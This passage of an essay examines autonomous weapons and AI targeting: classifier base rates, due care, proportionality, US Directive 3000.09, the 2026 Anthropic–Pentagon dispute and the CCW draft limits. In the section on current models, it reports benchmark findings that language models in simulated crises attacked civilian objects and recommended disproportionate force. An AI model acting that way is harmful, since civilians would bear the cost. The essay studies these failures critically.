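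The number of possible outcomes grows quickly with the area and duration of the search, as some invented numbers for the farming valley illustrate. Suppose a commander wants to launch a munition that strikes any flatbed truck carrying a long load. Each square kilometre holds one such truck at launch, and farmers there load another every half hour. If the munition searches one square kilometre for ten minutes, it will meet one truck or perhaps two, and the staff can look at the first before launch. If it searches 25 square kilometres for two hours, 125 trucks could trigger it, and 100 of them weren't yet carrying long loads when the commander made the assessment, so nobody can have checked them.

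The kind of target also matters, because some targets are more likely than others to become civilian before the strike. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then goes back to carrying only civilians before the strike. The bus looks the same throughout, but it was a military objective only by use, and that use has ended. Missiles, tanks, military radars and warships are military objectives by nature, so the ICRC considers them much less likely to have become civilian by the time of the strike.

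The difference grows with time. Suppose the army in the valley gives back one in ten of its requisitioned trucks every hour. Even if the staff correctly identified every military truck at launch, just under two percent of those trucks would be civilian again after ten minutes, and 19 percent after two hours. This would not happen with tanks, which have no civilian use. The munition would also encounter trucks that the army had never taken, which would match its target profile just as well.

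Armed forces already use most autonomous weapons under limits like these. For example, the guns that automatically protect a warship from incoming missiles fire at something that is military by nature, close to the ship and within a short time, and a sailor can stop them. The ICRC says that most autonomous weapons other than mines operate only where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, and that people supervise almost all of these weapons in real time.

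Neither of the attacks in Ukraine meets all the conditions. The Bakhmut drones flew a short distance to a place at the front where few civilians were likely to be, so they come fairly close to meeting the conditions on area and time, although how long they could search isn't public. They don't meet the condition on type of target, because the ICRC opposes any autonomous weapon that targets people. The Molniya had only one gas station to search and a narrow class of objects to look for. But a propane tank is not a military objective by nature, and an honest assessment before launch would have had to account for the intended outcome, a strike with customers beside the pumps.

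Restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature doesn't guarantee that a strike is lawful. A tank may be parked beside a school, or its crew may be climbing out to surrender. The user must still consider who could be near each tank, which is another reason to keep the attack to a small area and a short time. The restriction also has a military disadvantage, because it rules out autonomous attacks on a truck that really is carrying rockets. The army can still attack that truck with a weapon that a person aims, if it has one within range and the link holds.

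### A shell can't look again either

Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer with Jensen's point about thrown rocks, that armies have always used weapons that nobody can call back. An artillery shell falls where the gunner aimed it, even if a bus has arrived in the meantime. Kramer reports that some experts would go further and require future weapons to have AI, because a weapon that makes even an imperfect decision before it strikes is safer than a shell that can't detect what it will hit.

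The comparison is fair when it comes to cancelling an attack. If Russia had fired a rocket at the same gas station, nobody could have stopped it either, and the choice of site would have been just as bad. But a gunner meets the ICRC's demand in one important respect, because he chooses a spot that stays fixed after he fires and can usually predict roughly where and when the shell will land. A commander who sends a drone to search for a type of object knows less about where the harm will occur, even though the drone, unlike a shell, can detect objects.

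The strongest part of the reply is the last check. A person could choose and verify one target, such as a military fuel tank, and the drone could scan for people just before impact and turn away if it found any. Software that can only call off an attack can't add a victim by choosing a new target. Suppose that people have wandered into the danger area in ten of every 100 such attacks, and that the drone detects them in seven. It would endanger bystanders in three attacks, while a shell would endanger them in all ten. If the alternative really is a shell, an attacker who could use the drone would have trouble justifying the decision not to.

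Commanders could easily lose this advantage if they trusted the check and began to attack busier places. If people were present in 40 cases out of 100, the same software would miss them in 12, a worse result than the shells had at the quieter sites. The drone also needs somewhere to go when it turns away, because it is still carrying explosives.

In Zaporizhzhia, a check at the propane tanks would have come too late, because the drone never got that far. The drone would have needed to avoid the building and keep looking for people along its whole route through the city. A person is probably harder to spot from a moving aircraft than a large tank, but the Molniya already carried the camera and computer needed for such a check. If its builders could train it to find propane tanks, they would have to explain why they couldn't at least try to train it to find people and turn away.

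## A highly accurate model, worked through: what it can and cannot judge

Suppose the builders of such a drone succeed, and its software learns to tell people and vehicles apart almost without error. To judge whether an attacker who relies on software with, say, 99 percent accuracy has taken due care, we need to know how many civilians the software examines and what exactly it gets right 99 percent of the time.

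### Ten thousand vehicles

In this example, there are 10,000 vehicles on the roads in and around the farming valley. The army has requisitioned 100 of them, and civilians are using the other 9,900. A classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, examines every vehicle once. It correctly classifies 99 percent of the military vehicles and 99 percent of the civilian ones.

The classifier flags 99 of the 100 military vehicles. It also flags one percent of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, which is another 99. Half of the 198 flagged vehicles are therefore civilian, so if an officer knows only that the software has flagged a truck, there is a 50 percent chance that the truck is military. Statisticians call the share of military vehicles among all vehicles, here one percent, the base rate. When it is this low, a small error rate on civilian vehicles produces as many false alarms as correct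 detections. The overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because a program that never flagged anything would be right about 9,900 vehicles out of 10,000, which is also 99 percent.

If engineers raise the accuracy on civilian vehicles to 99.9 percent, the classifier still finds 99 military vehicles but flags only about ten civilian ones. Now 91 percent of the flagged vehicles are military, which matches the figure on the tired officer's screen, "launcher, 91%". About one in eleven trucks with that label is civilian.

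A second check can do even better. Suppose it has the same accuracy as the first classifier, 99 percent on each kind of vehicle, and examines only the 198 flagged vehicles. It confirms 98 of the military ones and wrongly confirms one of the civilian ones, but one more military truck escapes.

| Method | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flagged vehicles that is military |
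|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, 99% accurate on each kind | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| One classifier, 99.9% accurate on civilian vehicles | 99 | 10 | 91% |
| Two independent checks, each 99% accurate | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two checks that both mistake the same 50 farm trucks | 98 | 50 | 66% |

The third row depends on the two checks making unrelated mistakes. If 50 of the farmers' trucks carry irrigation pipe that looks just like a launch rail from above, a second program that uses the same kind of picture will probably make the same mistake as the first, and most of the benefit of a second check disappears.

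Some evidence suggests that different models share mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current general-purpose AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models failed that variant in 78 of 108 attempts, but failed the other three variants only 11 times in total. An army's second model may therefore make the same mistakes as its first, even if it comes from a different company.

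A person makes a more independent second check. On the candidate questions for this test, people did worst at arithmetic and logic and best at interpreting pictures, while the models did the reverse. A person and a model examining the same photograph probably won't make mistakes about the same trucks, as long as the person doesn't defer to the model. A different kind of evidence, such as a phone call to someone in the village, would be more independent still.

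### What the accuracy figure takes for granted

The example assumes that somebody already knows which 100 vehicles are military. Engineers need to know this to train and test a classifier, and for a requisitioned truck the label "military" is a legal conclusion. Suppose the people who label the training pictures mark as military every truck the army has ever taken, though a tenth of these have gone back to farm work. The classifier learns to do the same. It scores 99 percent against the labels, but about ten of its 99 supposedly correct finds are civilian trucks. Testing it again with the same labels wouldn't reveal this. The claim that Lavender's training examples included civil defence workers describes a mistake of this kind.

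The accuracy figure also applies only to the time and place of the test. If the harvest fills the roads with long loads and the error rate on civilian vehicles rises from one percent to five, the classifier flags 495 civilian vehicles, and five in six of all flagged vehicles are civilian. The civilian share can also rise when the error rates stay the same. If the army withdraws 90 of its trucks, the classifier finds the remaining ten and still flags 99 civilian vehicles. The commander would see a shorter list than the day before and might easily think it more accurate.

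The enemy will try to make the figure wrong. It can cover its launchers with farm tarpaulins, so that an attacker who wants to keep finding them has to accept weaker evidence, which puts more farmers on the list. It can also leave dummy launch rails beside farms. If a classifier was trained on last month's launchers, its training data contains no examples of either trick. General-purpose models have a related weakness. In eight percent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the model had answered a familiar version of the question and missed the detail the researchers had changed.

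Due care also requires some idea of when the software will fail. Suppose two classifiers are both right 99 percent of the time, but one fails only in fog, while the other's failures follow no pattern anyone can find. A commander can use the first carefully by not using it in fog. With the second, the commander knows roughly how many civilian trucks it will wrongly flag but has no way to predict which ones. Current general-purpose models are closer to the second kind. When one of the twelve best models in *Humanity's First Exam* failed anywhere in a group of four nearly identical variants, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time, so success on three variants was a poor guide to the fourth.

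A classification also describes a target only as it was when the image was taken, and a soldier can surrender while the missile is in the air. Software has an advantage over people here because it can recheck the scene many times a second without the lapses in attention that come with boredom, but rechecking helps only if the weapon can still turn away.

Finally, someone has to decide how likely it must be that a truck is military before it can be attacked. Let *p* be that probability, *A* the value of destroying a launcher, and *H* the badness of killing a farmer, measured on the same scale. Attacking is better than holding fire only if *p* × *A* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means that *p* must be greater than *H* ÷ (*A* + *H*). An army that sets the threshold at 50 percent treats killing a farmer as exactly as bad as destroying a launcher is good. At 91 percent it treats the farmer's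 death as about ten times as bad, and at 99 percent as 99 times as bad. Software can estimate *p* and apply a threshold, but it cannot learn from pictures of trucks how *H* compares with *A*. The formula also omits the option of looking again before deciding, which due care often calls for.

### How current models do

Armed forces are also adopting language models, which summarise intelligence and draft plans. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American contracts for them, including Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to draft plans and run them in simulated wars. Researchers have begun to test whether these models follow the law of war.

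Language models know the rules fairly well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military rules. The best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, answered about 95 percent correctly, and both are now long out of date. One question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians for a significant military advantage. A model can get it right by choosing the answer that just restates the rules on proportionality and precautions, without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

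Knowing the rule didn't ensure that a model followed it. Drinkall had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 play opposing nations in 90 simulated crises, and all three attacked civilian objects. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The average expected civilian casualties of the attacks rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

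*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a more demanding test of somewhat newer models. It asked nine models to write battle plans for 136 situations based on real conflicts since 1945. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92 percent of the points where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85 percent. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31 and 39 percent. Compressing one of these to save memory reduced its score from 31 percent to 7.5 percent. This matters for a drone without a radio link, which can use only the software that fits on board. Across all nine models, disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 percent of all violations.

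These scores should be read with caution. Three military lawyers turned the law into checklists, and three models, which were also being tested themselves, used the checklists to judge the plans. The lawyers had already done much of the difficult legal work by writing the checklists. In a trial on 27 cases, models agreed with human experts 89 percent of the time with the checklists and 71 percent of the time when relying on their own legal judgement.

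Li and colleagues' test of removing information bears most directly on due care. When they deleted 60 percent of the sentences describing a situation, the tactical quality of Claude Opus 4.6's plans fell from 0.84 to 0.52 on a scale from zero to one. When they replaced 40 percent of the details with contradictory reports, it fell to 0.48. The models didn't reliably become more cautious or ask for more information. If the text no longer mentioned nearby civilians but still gave troop numbers, they tended to base their recommendation on a comparison of the troop numbers. Given the same gap, a careful officer would try to find out where the civilians were.

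Newer models are considerably better, though nobody has published the same test for them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter test required a model to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, and the average for these five dropped to 86 percent. Much of that drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers in a row. A model that is right 99 percent of the time, with unrelated errors, will do this about 85 percent of the time. But an army that examines thousands of trucks also needs the software to be right every time, not just on average. Consistency is also improving quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed the stricter test on 50 percent of the groups of variants, and its successor, Fable 5.2, passed on 74 percent.

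The remaining errors are mostly visual. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of the wrong answers to misperceiving a picture, usually by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. In 40 percent of the failures they examined, the answer was off by one or wrong in a single element. An error that small would matter a great deal if a model were counting children in a courtyard in Kabul. Partly hidden objects were another recurring problem, and a tarpaulin would partly hide whatever it covered. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. Cutting one Gemini model's reasoning effort lowered its score on mathematical questions by 42 points and on visual ones by three. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

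These results do not show that people see better than the best models. The test included only questions that some model had failed and at least three of four people had solved, so it was bound to favour people. Even so, individual people got nine percent of the original questions wrong. The test used general-purpose models, and a specialised vehicle detector may do better or worse.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) tests models for bias by presenting the same attack twice with the nationalities swapped. In its example, a bomb aimed at one suspected militant destroys an apartment building and kills 106 civilians. With Saudi Arabia as the attacker, the model's answer begins with the verdict that this is a severe violation of the law and a likely war crime. With Yemen as the attacker, the same verdict is followed immediately by doubts about whether the scenario is realistic. One pair of answers proves little,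 but an army could run this kind of test on its own software very cheaply, using its own nationality as one of the two.

### Whether the harm would be excessive

Proportionality calls for a value judgement, unlike the questions so far, which have right answers even if they are hard to find. A truck, for example, is either in military use or not.

Suppose the launcher has stopped beside the market stalls and software predicts that a strike would kill eight people. The software may well predict this better than a staff officer with a map. Investigators can check the prediction afterwards by counting the dead, and engineers can use the result to improve the software, but the count cannot establish whether eight deaths were too many.

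Armies have tried to make this judgement more manageable by putting numbers on it. American forces used to work with a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed approval from someone more senior. It was sometimes zero, and in the campaign against Islamic State it varied with the type of target and how densely people lived around it. The Pentagon had removed these values from its doctrine by 2018. They were meant to send hard cases up the chain of command, not to define what the law allows. But a commander with a cut-off of ten may come to regard nine expected deaths as already approved, without really asking whether the target justifies them.

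Relying on numbers also leads people to focus on what is easy to count. In Vietnam, the American military scored thousands of hamlets on measures such as enemy presence and government control. Some of the reports behind the scores were subjective or manipulated, and the scores failed to capture what was happening in the villages. A targeting program could repeat this mistake faster. It would probably count likely deaths from blast and fragments, since methods for that exist. It might leave out the harm from fuel that explodes afterwards, or the families who lose their living when the market burns down. The officer would then weigh the advantage against a figure that is given to one decimal place but covers only part of the harm.

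An attacker must also take every feasible precaution before judging proportionality, and then weigh only the harm that remains. If the forecast is eight deaths at five o'clock, but the launcher isn't about to fire and the market closes at six, the right response is to wait an hour. A program built only to approve or reject a strike expected to kill eight people won't recommend waiting, but a better program could if its designers included that option.

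A model could learn the missing standard from experts only if they agreed on it. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*, tested whether they do. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the researchers presented two wartime scenarios to 289 academics from 11 countries who study the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public, and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. The academics and the officers understood the principle, and their answers varied with the factors that ought to matter, but neither group came reasonably close to agreement. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. Sulitzeanu-Kenan said that "nobody can actually say what this number should be", referring to the rate at which military value should convert into permitted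 deaths.

This result weakens the case for leaving proportionality to people. Whether the families by the market live may depend on which officer is on duty, and a model would at least treat similar cases alike. But the same result also removes the standard a model would need. Suppose three experienced officers would accept two, ten and 30 deaths for the same launcher. A model trained on all three might settle on the average, 14, and give that answer every time, though none of the officers would agree with it. A model trained only on American officers would permit more deaths than one trained only on Israeli officers, yet both could have excellent accuracy scores.

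The experiment asked for numbers, but people who disagree about whether ten deaths are too many may all agree that 300 are. Software could safely identify such extreme cases. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical sequel by three of the researchers, doubts that experts can offer much practical guidance where they disagree, and turns to virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute wants the law to concentrate on what an army does before it decides to attack and how it investigates the harm afterwards. That seems more practical and brings proportionality back towards due care, because an officer can show that the staff looked for a way to avoid any deaths, but can't prove that eight deaths was the right number to accept.

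### The case for relying on the machine

The strongest defence of autonomous weapons starts from what people are like in war. Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and stays calm. Real soldiers are tired and frightened, and decades of psychological research have documented how badly people judge under such conditions. Heller also argues that the law requires less human understanding than critics assume, and that people, too, often lack the understanding it does require. Compassion may sometimes save someone, but Heller thinks anger and stress do more harm than compassion does good. Heller expects autonomous weapons eventually to follow the law better than soldiers "ever have or ever will".

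The Kabul strike supports much of Heller's argument, because the watchers' theory about the driver distorted how they interpreted eight hours of video. Experts' disagreement over proportionality also fits his argument, since it shows that human judgement is unreliable even outside combat.

But human failings alone don't show that a particular machine is better. To show that, someone has to test people and software on the same trucks under the same conditions and count the errors of both. Armies also avoid leaving a frightened soldier to decide alone when they can, so the software should be compared with a well-run staff. If the software still did better, an army that kept relying on people alone just because they were people would have a hard time justifying that choice to the farmers.

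Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, ask how reliable such a machine would have to be. They compare it to a bridge. No bridge can withstand every flood, so society decides how strong a bridge must be. If an engineer meets that standard and an exceptional flood still destroys the bridge, the deaths may be nobody's fault. They call the required reliability the tolerance level. They suggest that a weapon might meet it even if it attacked one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. In the valley, two independent checks come very close to that ratio, but a single classifier that is right 99 percent of the time does not.

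Simpson and Müller require that the weapon expose civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as is technologically feasible. If both conditions hold, civilians on the enemy's side have reason to accept the weapon, much as villagers below a dam accept a small risk that it will burst because it protects them from a larger risk of floods. Simpson and Müller deny that an army may raise the risk to civilians to protect its soldiers, so their standard is stricter than Kasher and Yadlin's.

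This is a serious answer to anyone who would reject a weapon for making any mistakes, but the first condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose human crews would wrongly attack 20 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, more or less at random. Each driver then faces a risk of about one in 500. The better classifier wrongly flags only ten vehicles, half as many. But if all ten belong to the 200 farmers carrying irrigation pipe, each of those farmers faces a risk of one in 20, about 25 times as high as before.

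Simpson and Müller's own principles count against such a weapon. They accept, following the philosopher James Lenman, that whoever imposes a risk must take precautions for the sake of each person affected and not just to reduce the total. For example, they object to a policy that would cut expected deaths in a population from 40 to 11 by making one person in 20 five times as likely to die. By the same reasoning, an army would need to know how its classifier treats farmers with pipe before it could claim the valley was safer.

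If people and models tend to make different mistakes, using both will often give the lowest feasible risk. The second condition would then require an army to keep a human check for as long as there is time for it and it catches errors that the software misses.

An army also can't tell from one strike whether it is meeting the standard. Simpson and Müller compare this to a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in some patients. One such patient proves nothing, so the regulator has to know how many people took the drug and how many of them hallucinated. For a targeting model, the equivalent would be a random sample of past strikes, which is still missing for Gaza. Simpson and Müller conclude that governments have a duty to regulate such weapons, but a regulator would have little basis for doing so without this evidence.

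### What a better model would not settle

Better engineering could answer many of the objections. False alarms will fall as classifiers improve and armies add independent checks. Visual mistakes are already becoming rarer, and engineers can train models to hold fire or flag the target for another look when information is missing. Problems with labels and deception will remain, because warring parties keep changing how they use and hide trucks, but staff can manage them if they keep collecting new examples and retesting. None of these objections rules out, in principle, using software to classify vehicles.

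Better weapons strengthen the objection that democracies may find it easier to go to war if machines replace soldiers and fewer people die. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection and thinks critics understate it, because fewer civilian deaths would also make war easier politically. He adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect, so it is really an objection to modern warfare.

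Two other objections would apply even to a perfect classifier. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Heller quotes, calls autonomous weapons wrong in themselves because they violate a requirement of "respect for the humanity of our enemies". Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, held that a human should decide afresh each time whether to use lethal force, even if a machine would be more accurate.

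Heller replies that the objection depends on an outdated picture of war in which enemies meet face to face. This is fair, since an artillery crew doesn't consider the humanity of each person under its shells, and few people think artillery is wrong in itself. He also argues, much as Wood does, that a machine only applies rules that people gave it, so a human has decided to kill whenever it kills. This reply is less complete, because the person who wrote "flatbed with a long load" into the target profile decided to attack a kind of truck and may never have considered anyone who drives one. If respect means that somebody must have grounds for believing that this particular person may be attacked, it comes close to the duty to verify, and an attacker can show it by using software that provides such grounds. If it means that a human must make a fresh decision about each death, most modern bombardment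 fails too.

The remaining question is who is responsible for the judgement. Sparrow asks in an earlier article who should stand trial if an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that the designers couldn't predict the attack, the commander didn't order it and nobody can punish a machine. Simpson and Müller reply that a commander who arms a child is responsible for the killings that follow, because the child isn't competent to bear that responsibility, and that the same is true of a commander who deploys a machine.

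Their answer works for mistakes that a competent commander would have prevented. It is less clear how it applies when the weapon meets its tolerance level and still kills a farmer. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for that death. But whoever chose the tolerance level also chose how many farmers the army was prepared to kill by mistake, and should be able to defend that number to the farmer's family.

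The same holds for proportionality, even with a much better model than any that exists. Suppose a model could predict what a panel of the wisest commanders and lawyers would conclude after a week of discussion. An officer who followed its advice would probably do better than one who relied on instinct, and ignoring it might be careless. Officers already take advice from lawyers who know more than they do. But an officer who approves a strike expected to kill eight people is himself claiming that the launcher is worth those eight lives. If his only support for that claim is that the software is usually right, he has a reason to trust the software but has not said what made this launcher worth eight lives.

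## Rules on delegation: the United States directive and the Geneva draft

An officer is more likely to ask why destroying a launcher would justify eight deaths if a rule requires him to. Two texts are attempts to turn such care into rules about machines. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs how American forces build and use weapons with autonomous functions, and it leaves much to the commander's judgment. In Geneva, a group of government experts has spent three years drafting limits that could one day go into a treaty. Both texts deal mainly with weapons and barely cover software that recommends targets.

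### What the directive asks of a commander

The directive's best-known sentence requires designers to build weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Hammerton, in *LAWS Need Laws*, argues that this requires much less than having a person approve each strike. The judgement can cover when and where to use a weapon without covering whom it will hit. A commander who sends a munition over the farming valley to look for flatbeds has exercised judgement by choosing the weapon, the area, the hour and the target profile. The directive gives no test for whether that level of judgement was appropriate.

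The United States directive is deliberately vague about how much human judgement is required. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) quotes a paper that the United States submitted to the Geneva talks in 2018, which argues that no single level of human judgement suits every context and that the right level can differ even between functions of the same weapon. This argument is reasonable within limits, since a sailor can't examine each missile that a ship's automatic gun shoots down, and the missiles have no civilians aboard.

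The same paper calls it "misplaced" to focus on defining "meaningful human control", the standard that the ICRC and many campaigners prefer, because an operator can have complete control of a weapon and still use it badly. In the Kabul strike, for example, people controlled the drone throughout but misjudged the driver.

For the United States, the key issue is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. That standard deals with malfunctions, but a weapon that works as intended still kills the wrong people if the intention is mistaken. In Minab, the missiles apparently hit exactly what the officers had meant to hit. The directive therefore needs its other main clause, which requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war.

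The phrase "appropriate care" appears again in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States drew up in 2023. By September 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, agreeing that their personnel should exercise appropriate care in developing, deploying and using military AI. West points out that the phrase isn't a term from the law of war. She takes it to mean that commanders and operators make conscious decisions suited to the context, knowing how the system works, what the target and its surroundings are like, and what the law requires.

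This comes close to due care where knowledge is concerned, but it omits Walzer's condition that the attacker accept some burden. Suppose the commander knows that the munition confuses irrigation pipe with launch rails, and that it is harvest time. On West's reading, he must take both facts into account. Whether he must also wait a week, or risk a patrol to look at the trucks, depends on the law of feasible precautions, to which the declaration adds nothing.

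### Senior review and its exceptions

The directive is more specific about who must approve a new autonomous weapon. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development starts. The weapon needs a second review before it reaches the troops, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

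Several kinds of weapon don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming, against objects

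The munition that hunts flatbeds fits none of these exceptions, so it would need both reviews. The officials would ask whether it works in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to fool it. They would also ask whether it finishes its attacks within the time and area its commander intends and, if it can't, whether it breaks off or requests an operator's input. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal one.

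Hammerton calls the review process inchoate and says it lacks a clear framework for assessing safety. That is partly unfair, since the directive names the officials and lists what they must consider. But it sets no maximum error rate, so the officials could approve a munition that wrongly struck one farm truck in ten if they thought the military advantage justified it. The clause on time and area is also weaker than it looks, because the commander's intentions set the limit. A weapon that searched 25 square kilometres for two hours would comply if the commander intended it to.

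The officials also review a type of weapon rather than each attack. They may have approved the munition based on desert tests, years before anyone sends it to this valley. The 2023 version requires a new review when the intended targets or operating environment differ substantially from those already approved. Reprogramming a radar-hunting munition to hunt trucks would clearly require one. The start of the harvest is a less clear case, although it could easily change the error rate more.

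Since December 2024, Congress has required the Pentagon to report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The 2026 changes most relevant to delegation were made outside the directive. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their products. A new joint targeting doctrine followed in April, which envisages AI starting some targeting steps under human supervision.

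### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was already using on classified networks, refused to accept those terms unless they barred the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

The company's argument on weapons was mainly about reliability. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to run them and couldn't be trusted to show the judgement of trained soldiers. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, but said it had not accepted.

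Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use the models in weapons without human involvement, and that the law and the department's own policies already governed such use. They objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out, because a commander in an emergency can't stop to negotiate with a company about its terms of use.

The test results from that period support Amodei on general-purpose models, since even Anthropic's model, the best in Li and colleagues' tests, sometimes broke the law. They provide little evidence about a specialised program that recognises radars. The Pentagon's point about suppliers is also serious, because voters can remove a government that sets bad rules for its army, but not the head of a company.

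The assurance that policy already covered the matter is weaker, since the directive allows fully autonomous weapons that pass review. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. Under that agreement, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This clause may also exclude very little, because the directive requires human judgement, which the United States has insisted for years is different from human control.

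On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation. Both rulings were interim, and neither settled how reliable a model must be before an army can give it a weapon.

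Anthropic's exception for fully autonomous weapons covered about as much of the targeting process as the directive does. The company accepted the use of Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. If Claude had read the file on the flatbed and advised an officer that the flatbed was probably a launcher, the exception would not have applied, because the officer would still have made the decision.

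### What the Geneva group drafted

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with 128 member states and five protocols, each restricting a kind of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports. The wording let states work on the same text whether or not they wanted a treaty.

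The draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), combines prohibitions with practical measures. It would prohibit the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if its users can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which joins the American term to the one the Americans dislike. States should secure this through five measures:

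1. A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations, especially the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets.
2. Users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
3. The weapon can't significantly change the parameters of its mission without a human, for example by learning during the flight.
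4. Users can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
5. Users keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects".

The second measure asks states to impose limits, whereas the directive requires the weapon to act as its commander intended. The measure gives no figures for those limits, but the prohibition on unpredictable effects partly makes up for this. A commander who let a munition search 25 square kilometres of the valley for two hours would struggle to show that he had anticipated the effects, but he probably could if it searched one square kilometre for ten minutes.

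Limiting the number of engagements reduces the total harm from bad verification but doesn't improve the verification itself. Suppose the army sends ten munitions and half of the trucks that match the profile are civilian. Ten strikes would hit about five civilian trucks, and a limit of two strikes would reduce that to about one. Each strike would still be as likely as before to hit a civilian truck.

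The fourth measure has a gap because "and/or" makes its two halves alternatives. A drone that has no radio link but carries a timer that destroys it after an hour would comply, even though nobody could turn it away if a school bus stopped beside the target. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia would have needed only such a timer to comply with the measure, though it would still have broken the draft's separate ban on attacking civilian objects.

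### What the text lost on the way to agreement

The ICRC reads the fifth measure as limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, which would have barred them from attacking the requisitioned truck. By July 2026 the measure was no longer in the draft. In a working paper that August, the ICRC called the remaining text a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations but asked the group to restore this restriction.

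It also proposed a new prohibition on systems that can be triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The wording follows the 1997 mine ban treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't put civilians, or wounded or surrendering soldiers, at serious risk of unlawful attack. It adds that armed groups and criminals might acquire the weapons, and that police forces might adopt them even though human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort. In December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, renewed the call for a ban on anti-personnel systems.

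The two proposals protect different people. The ban on targeting people would rule out the drones that searched for soldiers near Bakhmut. It wouldn't protect a farmer driving a flatbed truck, because the target profile represents the truck, not its driver. He would depend on the other proposal, which restricts targets to military objectives by nature.

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from the second day, Human Rights Watch urged states to keep the human oversight, the operational limits, the rule that only a human can change the targets, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. It also wanted "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control". At one point the text read "control and human judgment", which could suggest that something other than a human exercises control.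 According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but could accept the new one because the text specified elsewhere that humans exercise control.

On the Thursday, the chair circulated a revision that dropped a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters. The December draft had said that states "shall refrain" from making or transferring weapons that can't comply with the law. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, the chair explains that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Switzerland called the revision a minimum and warned against further cuts, and South Korea said the group had reached its destination. The chair then moved the paragraphs on the human role to an informal session that evening.

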